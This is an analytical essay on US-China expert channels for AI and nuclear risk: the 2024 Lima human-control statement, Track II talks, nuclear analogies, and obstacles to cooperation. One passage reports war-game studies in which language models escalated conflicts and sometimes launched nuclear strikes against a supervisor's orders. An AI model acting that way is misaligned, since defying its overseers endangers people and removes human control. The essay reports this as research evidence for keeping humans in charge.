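On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). By then American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons unofficially for several years, and some of them think their talks helped.

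### What the leaders agreed in Lima

Sullivan did not think anyone was about to let AI launch nuclear weapons. He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on practically anything in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start.

The principle requires very little of either government, since neither has to open a missile base or show anyone its software. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adds that the declaration was not a formal agreement, and that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement.

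The principle also covers only the decision to use the weapons. Software could still sort signals from early-warning satellites, or recommend a response to a president who has ten minutes to choose one. A person would make the decision, but might have little basis for questioning the software's output. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, warns that in any war, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

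### Did unofficial talks prepare the statement?

The best-known claim concerns the Track II talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University, where Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official under Biden, led the American delegation. Kahl said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, that the talks had shown both sides wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud the two presidents had endorsed this aim. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the talks, went further and traced the presidents' agreement to a glossary of AI terms that the two teams published in August 2024.

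The organisers had nuclear history in mind from the start. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the talks at Brookings, feared an arms race in which each country built up military AI because the other did. He thought useful nuclear non-proliferation rules had begun between two superpowers and then spread to other countries, and he hoped rules on AI could spread the same way. The teams met privately and published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely.

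Early on, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail, which Meserole considers among the most useful things they did. If American officers believe that the Chinese army does not understand how unreliable AI can be, they may expect it to deploy weapons before they are safe, and feel they must hurry too. A memo showing that Chinese experts know about the same failures removes that reason to rush.

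The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system made a mistake and either country could have been responsible. The first set already included nuclear weapons. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop.

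These accounts show that participants had discussed the principle before the presidents announced it, but not that either president got it from them. When a reporter asked Sullivan how China came to change its position, he told the reporter to ask Beijing and did not mention any unofficial talks. Kahl would have known whom to brief in Washington, but he did not say he had briefed anyone.

An unnamed participant in another Track II meeting, held in Thailand in May 2024, made a more modest claim. The participant told DefenseScoop (2024) that without such dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the presidents' summit in November 2023, because officials on both sides first had to feel comfortable recommending a complicated subject to their leaders. The claim is plausible, but it concerns the agenda of an earlier summit, and the participant had an interest in making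 Track II look useful.

The newsletter aisafetychina instead credits the official talks on AI that the two governments held in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks seem an unlikely source. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls them "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast from Geneva and says the two delegations arrived expecting different agendas. Hass takes part in the unofficial channel, so he isn't a neutral judge, but earlier accounts of mismatched delegations support him.

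The idea was also too widely known to be credited to any one channel. Before the November 2023 summit, American experts told Breaking Defense (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023) that keeping AI out of nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and there were already signs that China was receptive.

China's change of position needs the most explanation. In October 2024, the Biden administration had already forbidden using AI to bypass its procedures for launching nuclear weapons. China had resisted making a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing recalled that China had recently refused to sign a text in Seoul that, in the reporter's words, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Five years of private talks might explain why Chinese experts found the principle acceptable, but not why Xi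 accepted it in November after his government had rejected the Seoul text. He may have preferred a single sentence agreed with one other president to a longer document drafted by many countries.

The talks probably made the principle more familiar and easier to accept, at least in Beijing. They would deserve much more credit if a note emerged from before November 2024 in which the Tsinghua team proposed the sentence to the Chinese foreign ministry.

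### Have the two countries repeated it?

Biden left office two months later, and Sullivan said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would keep to the agreement. In May 2026, before Trump visited Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two leaders could reaffirm the agreement and perhaps go further.

They came closest in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "superintelligence", the administration's term for AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that he also said AI should not be allowed to take major military actions autonomously.

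Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it applies to all military decisions, but the 2024 statement is still the firmer commitment. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who approves a computer's list of targets without reading it is still involved in the decision. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's official news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

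In his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggests asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the original sentence, then extending it to other weapons that are important for deterrence. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, partly because AI may have some benefits there.

### An older nuclear channel and the Nobel laureates

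American and Chinese nuclear scientists were meeting long before these talks. CISAC, the committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that met Soviet scientists in the 1980s, has also met the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control since late that decade. In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese. At the Brookings event, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua named a different model for the AI glossary, though it looks like a direct copy of the 2008 one. She was encouraged by a nuclear glossary that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

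A weapons scientist who attended both channels could vouch for AI researchers to the people who run China's nuclear forces. The experts who described the Brookings–Tsinghua talks in 2025 mostly had other backgrounds, including defence policy, AI, cyber security and war games. Schneider is affiliated with Stanford's CISAC, which is separate from the Academy's committee of the same abbreviation. Xiao said nearly thirty Chinese experts had contributed in some way, so some of them may have known the nuclear scientists better than the public speakers did.

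In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, a group of Nobel laureates met nuclear experts in Chicago and called on nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over nuclear command. A year later, the assembly in Italy produced a declaration on both nuclear weapons and AI. Well-known scientists can bring the principle of human control to public attention, as Russell and Einstein did with the danger of hydrogen bombs. But China and the United States had already accepted that principle in general terms, and the laureates could not tell them how to check each other's software.

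### What AI researchers borrow from nuclear experts

Much of the contact between the two fields takes place through written work. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She found four main subjects: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

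One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They also argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. Chinese officials who suspect that an AI slowdown would keep them behind are making much the same objection as Soviet officials did.

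Other writers adapt nuclear strategy more directly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose a version of mutual assured destruction in which a state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligent AI can expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. Another proposal, "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would restrict the supply of advanced computer chips, as governments restrict uranium and plutonium. Hatz notes that such plans depend on a club of advanced countries, an arrangement that critics of the nuclear rules have long called unfair.

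In 2019 Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, examined the role of experts and drew three lessons for military AI from experience with nuclear weapons. Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organised communities of experts can get arms control started, and complicated military systems will have accidents even when people supervise them. The second lesson draws on Adler's account of the American arms controllers. The third suggests that the Lima principle may not be enough, because a human in control can still act on a false alarm.

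In 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when rivals help each other with nuclear safety. Hatz reports that Ding compared American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. He found that cooperation depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A country can explain a simple safety idea without giving much away, but a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, and each side risks revealing how its weapons work.

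Ding applies this to proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans and Chinese could easily agree that AI should have such a lock, but building one together might require them to show each other how their military systems work. His argument also helps explain why the two governments could make the Lima statement, which didn't require either to share any technology.

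This kind of borrowing can be useful, but it isn't cooperation. An AI researcher can read about the Baruch Plan without meeting a nuclear expert, let alone one from a rival country. Hatz searched only for work in English, so her review isn't a good guide to what Chinese researchers have taken from nuclear history.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), both at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers and arms control experts to work together. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but that its experts are not ready for AI, so AI researchers should help lead the technical work.

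Their best example is checking compliance. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Both sides could accept the reading because it was a physical measurement. AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI systems, but their methods do not yet give answers that all experts would accept.

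AI researchers can already provide evidence that nuclear experts could not produce alone about how AI models behave in simulated conflicts. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of twelve newer models had similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders. Newer systems may behave differently, and a game is a poor substitute for a real crisis, but an officer deciding whether to let AI recommend a response would want to know about these results.

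Fujimoto and Benz are less convincing about why nuclear weapons should be the model. They argue partly that the AI community already finds the ideas of nuclear deterrence intuitive. This makes the comparison quick to explain, but a misleading comparison can be intuitive too. They mention chemical weapons treaties as another source of lessons, then set them aside to keep the argument simple. Those treaties might be more helpful on at least one point, because their inspectors have long dealt with private companies that make useful products from dangerous ingredients.

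### Is AI enough like a nuclear weapon?

Critics of comparing AI to nuclear weapons have three main objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, used in hospitals and offices as well as armies, while nuclear weapons have one narrow use. Private companies are developing AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is also software, which is easier to hide than a missile or a uranium plant. Edelman, of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, raises the second objection in the Brookings podcast. He often hears proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. But intergovernmental bodies generally do not invite companies, and no state has a monopoly on AI.

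Hatz accepts that the two technologies are very different but argues that most writers do not need them to be alike. Writers can use nuclear history to find language for describing rivalry, to see which policies are likely to fail, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They also learn something useful when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI.

This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying its institutions. We also can't tell from it how often the comparison misleads people, because Hatz left out work that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and some of that work may have used the analogy badly. A minister who hears that AI needs its own atomic energy agency may forget how AI differs from nuclear technology.

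The objections are weaker when the rule is narrow. Governments own nuclear forces, so an agreement on who may launch them does not depend on private companies or restrict AI in hospitals. Detection is the only remaining problem, because neither country can see how much the other relies on software in a crisis. The narrowness of the rule may be why human control of nuclear weapons was among the first things the two governments could agree on, while a limit on developing advanced AI remains much harder.

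### Have AI contacts helped nuclear talks?

Nuclear experience has helped AI experts talk to each other. It was Meserole's reason for starting with two countries and Xiao's reason for thinking a glossary was possible. Arms control organisations, including the Chinese association that discussed AI and biology with NTI, have also provided meeting places.

The Lima statement is the best evidence that cooperation on AI has helped cooperation on nuclear weapons. China had long avoided talks on limiting its nuclear weapons, but by discussing AI it could say something about them without discussing how many it had. Sullivan hoped the statement would be a foundation for reducing nuclear risks more generally. But the Brookings–Tsinghua talks covered AI and national security from the beginning, and nuclear weapons came up in their first scenarios. The experts did not form ties over AI and later use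 them to work on a separate nuclear subject, so the evidence is weak at most.

There is little sign that the foundation has supported anything else. In May 2026 Trump said he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on Trump's visit to China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, had expired that February.

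In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times article *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China still rejects three-way negotiations on reducing weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. If AI talks had made Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate over warheads, this meeting would have been an obvious time to show it.

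ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* offers a less hopeful reading, in which China is trying to match the other nuclear powers before it negotiates and may do the same with AI. Sun thinks that nuclear secrecy and a lack of trust will prevent detailed talks on AI in nuclear command for some time, and he recommends working more on less sensitive problems.

He does suggest one project that would need both kinds of expert. They would break down a nuclear weapons system into the steps from deployment to a decision to fire, and look for what AI could do wrong at each one. Nuclear officers know the steps, and AI researchers know how the software fails. They could start with an imaginary country's forces, as Schneider did, so that nobody had to describe their own country's.

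## What stops experts from carrying cooperation between rival states?

Sun's plan to work through an imaginary country's nuclear forces would need Chinese and American specialists to meet, speak fairly freely and show each other some technical evidence. All three have become harder since 2018. Both governments now treat scientists partly as a security problem, companies keep much of the evidence about advanced AI to themselves, and some delegates can say only what their government allows. A dispute over Taiwan can also stop talks on unrelated subjects. Even so, several unofficial dialogues have continued.

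### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), by Yu Xie and colleagues, counts about 150 academics under investigation and about two dozen facing charges. The cases often failed, according to Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022). The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, defended the motives for the cases but admitted that the programme had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard when prosecuting conduct linked to China.

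The programme frightened far more people than it charged. Xie's team surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States and found that 72% felt unsafe, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought of leaving. The team warned that these figures were probably too high, because the sample was not random. The Committee of 100 (2021), a Chinese American organisation, reports that 64% of the 123 Chinese faculty who answered a survey at the University of Michigan felt unsafe.

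A survey described by Inside Higher Ed is more informative because it included other scientists for comparison. It found that 50.7% of the Chinese scientists feared government surveillance, compared with 11.7% of the others, and that 19.5% of the Chinese respondents had unexpectedly ended or suspended work with colleagues in China. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China, although most of those still in the United States intended to stay.

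*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which in 2018 began asking universities about undisclosed foreign funding. It compared 35,140 American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output fell by 2.1% relative to the second group's, and citations of its papers fell by 10.1%. The decline began before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pandemic is unlikely to explain all of it. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they were less willing to start new projects with people in China.

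American scientists with Chinese co-authors also went on to receive 17.5% less federal funding a year than matched scientists without them. The estimate comes from *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared 6,926 scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who did not. Many of those with Chinese co-authors changed research topics, which protected their grants in less sensitive fields but not in fields such as nanotechnology. The study measures the effect of worsening US-China relations in general, so the China Initiative may account for only part of the loss.

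These losses make it harder to carry cooperation between rival states, because researchers with careers in both countries are best placed to introduce one side to the other. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of the founders of IDAIS, had such careers. A young scientist who avoids joint projects today will have fewer friends in the other country in twenty years.

American policy has not relaxed much. In January 2026 Congress dropped a proposal to revive the China Initiative, according to *Community Victory* (2026), by the campaign group AASF. But six months later the National Science Foundation announced that researchers could not use its money to work with organisations on the government's restricted lists. *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on China, urged every other federal agency to do the same.

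### Fewer joint papers, or different partners?

Whether joint publication appears to be declining depends on whether one counts the share of papers or their number. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025. But China's total output more than doubled, so the number of these papers rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. A falling share can simply mean that Chinese scientists are publishing more papers without foreign co-authors.

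Research collaboration between China and the United States has shrunk. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, which covers 74 critical technologies, finds that it peaked in 2019. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by 2024. The United States was still China's largest partner, but Chinese researchers had built up their ties with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

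This change of partners may explain why two findings seem to conflict. Wagner found that international collaboration held up best in sensitive fields such as computer science and engineering, and thinks scientists kept their most valuable partners despite the political pressure. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that American and Chinese co-authorship fell by about 20%, with the largest losses in sensitive areas of engineering. The findings can both be right if Chinese engineers replaced American co-authors with researchers from other countries. If so, Wagner's figures are weak evidence that scientists in rival states are still working together.

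Cooperation between American and Chinese researchers has also weakened in AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University figures showing that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. It links a later fall in international work on machine learning to weaker ties between the two countries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 1.4 million AI publications, describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation". Cooperation on AI safety seems to have held up better, since Bucknall and colleagues found that China remained the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers.

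### China's limits on its own experts

China also restricts its scientists' travel. Prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists have faced limits for years. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies now needed official approval to go abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). By late September the authorities had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some of them (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules cover.

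Other rules limit what experts can share once they meet. Since July 2026, China has restricted sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance across borders in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Chinese law also requires a government security assessment before an organisation sends "important data" abroad. A Chinese engineer who wanted to show an American colleague the records of a safety test would have to work out whether either rule applied, and might well decide not to try.

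Chinese participants don't need permission to leave the country when meetings are held in China, as two of the five IDAIS meetings have been. But American participants may worry about how a trip there will look to investigators at home. Meeting in a third country such as Singapore is easier for the Americans, but the Chinese participants still need permission to leave.

### Evidence that experts cannot see

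The companies that build advanced AI hold the most important evidence about it, so scientists from rival states may have nothing to compare even if they trust each other completely. At a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that outsiders could learn little about how these companies manage risk beyond what the companies publish. Some suggested giving sensitive details to trusted evaluators instead of the public. This would help American regulators, but a company is unlikely to choose a Chinese scientist as a trusted evaluator.

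Governments also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, the United States briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Tanner and colleagues report that even countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supplies, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. A restriction based on nationality can exclude a Canadian such as Yoshua Bengio as well as a Chinese citizen such as Yao, so it may also disrupt safety research among friendly countries.

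The September accusation that six Chinese firms had copied American models created another difficulty. According to Lim and Kok, the American agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. The firms allegedly used distillation, which requires collecting large numbers of a model's answers. Safety testers also send a model many questions and record its answers. A company watching its own traffic may therefore struggle to tell a Chinese safety test from an attempt to copy the model, and it has strong reason to block both.

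Secrecy is less strict on the Chinese side. Chinese companies have released many of their models openly, so an American scientist can download one and test it without asking anybody. This is the closest AI researchers come to the ozone scientists' freedom to measure the atmosphere themselves. But participants at the July meeting thought Chinese companies were becoming more selective about what they released. If the best Chinese models are no longer open, each country's experts will have to take more of the other's claims on trust, as Lederberg did when Soviet doctors told him about the anthrax outbreak.

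### Delegates who cannot dissent

A government that approves foreign travel can choose who attends a dialogue abroad. It can also discourage delegates from embarrassing officials, because those who do may not get permission for the next trip. Haas's test requires experts to publicly withdraw advice that the evidence contradicts, but delegates who have to keep to an official line cannot do this, whatever they think privately.

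In the collection of essays by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival but criticises nothing that Beijing has done. Tanner and colleagues, by contrast, cite an article in which one of them, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, attacked his own government's "embargo" on Anthropic's models. Xiao may believe every word she wrote, but foreign readers cannot tell, because they do not know whether she could have published criticism of Beijing.

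American delegates also have reasons to be cautious. For example, a former official may hope to return to government, or a company employee may have a duty to protect secrets. These pressures are usually weaker, because an American who loses a job for speaking out can look for another and can still leave the country.

An official position can still be worth hearing, particularly before a government has announced it. When Chinese participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks backed human control of nuclear launches, they may have been saying only what their government would allow, but their support suggested that a formal proposal might succeed. A delegate who reflects official thinking may be a better guide to what Beijing will sign than an independent scientist whom no minister consults.

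Such delegates are much less useful for finding out whether a government is telling the truth, as the American biologists who met Soviet colleagues in the 1980s eventually discovered. A dialogue on AI would be similarly weak at revealing whether a Chinese or American laboratory had hidden a serious accident. That evidence would have to come from company records, outside tests or legally required reports.

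### Did scientists keep talking when governments stopped?

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In response, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including drugs, crime and climate change. Climate change was unrelated to the visit, and China had as much to lose from it as the United States did. The two governments resumed climate talks that November, after their presidents met, but did not agree to restore military contacts until a year later.

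In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023.

Unofficial contacts continued after the official nuclear talks were suspended in 2024. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their glossary of AI terms the month after the suspension, and IDAIS met in Venice in September. The Lima statement followed two months later, while the talks were still suspended.

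The evidence for 2022 is weaker. Xiao, who took part in Track II dialogues, writes that they "continued quietly" through the recent tensions. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have averaged about two rounds a year, but without a date for each round we cannot rule out a gap after Pelosi's visit. IDAIS held its first meeting in October 2023, before the governments had agreed to restore military contacts, so the freeze did not prevent scientists from starting a new dialogue.

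These examples probably make unofficial channels look sturdier than they are, because failed dialogues often end without any public notice. China's scientists stayed away from Pugwash for years after 1964, which shows that a government can end unofficial contact when it wants to. Beijing may have let the AI talks continue because they committed it to nothing and let it hear what Americans were thinking. That would still be a good reason to hold them, but it suggests that Beijing might be more likely to end them if they began to affect policy.

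### One broad network or separate channels?

Organisers who want cooperation to spread could set up a single network that discusses AI, biology and nuclear weapons together, or keep a specialist channel for each. A single network makes introductions easier and lets members rely on trust that took years to build. It also suits problems that cross subjects, such as AI's role in nuclear command. If one subject becomes too sensitive, members can turn to another without finding new partners.

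Specialist channels let people discuss details and give governments fewer reasons to object. A nuclear scientist at a meeting on warheads has one set of secrets to protect, but if the meeting also covers AI and pathogens, officials from three ministries may want a say in who attends. A specialist channel, such as the proposed alert system for AI incidents, can also start while rival states still disagree about almost everything else.

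Using a separate channel for each of three subjects, instead of one network for all of them, makes a complete breakdown less likely but partial ones more frequent. Suppose each channel has a 20% chance of closing in a given year. With one network, there is a 20% chance of losing everything at once. With three channels that close independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1%, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

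Keeping official talks on different subjects separate does not always protect them. In August 2022 China suspended talks on several unrelated subjects on the same day. In July 2024 it suspended only the nuclear talks, and AI discussions went on. Separation seems to help when a government wants to send a limited signal, but not when it wants to punish its rival broadly. Unofficial talks may be better protected in the second case, since cancelling a scholars' meeting that few people have heard of sends no public message.

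Separate channels that share a few members would probably work better. The INHR and CNAS working group on AI and biology, an offshoot of their dialogue on military AI, comes close to this design. The shared members should probably be organisers and retired officials rather than engineers from leading AI companies. A Chinese engineer may need permission for every trip, and an American one would have to explain each meeting to an employer with secrets to protect.
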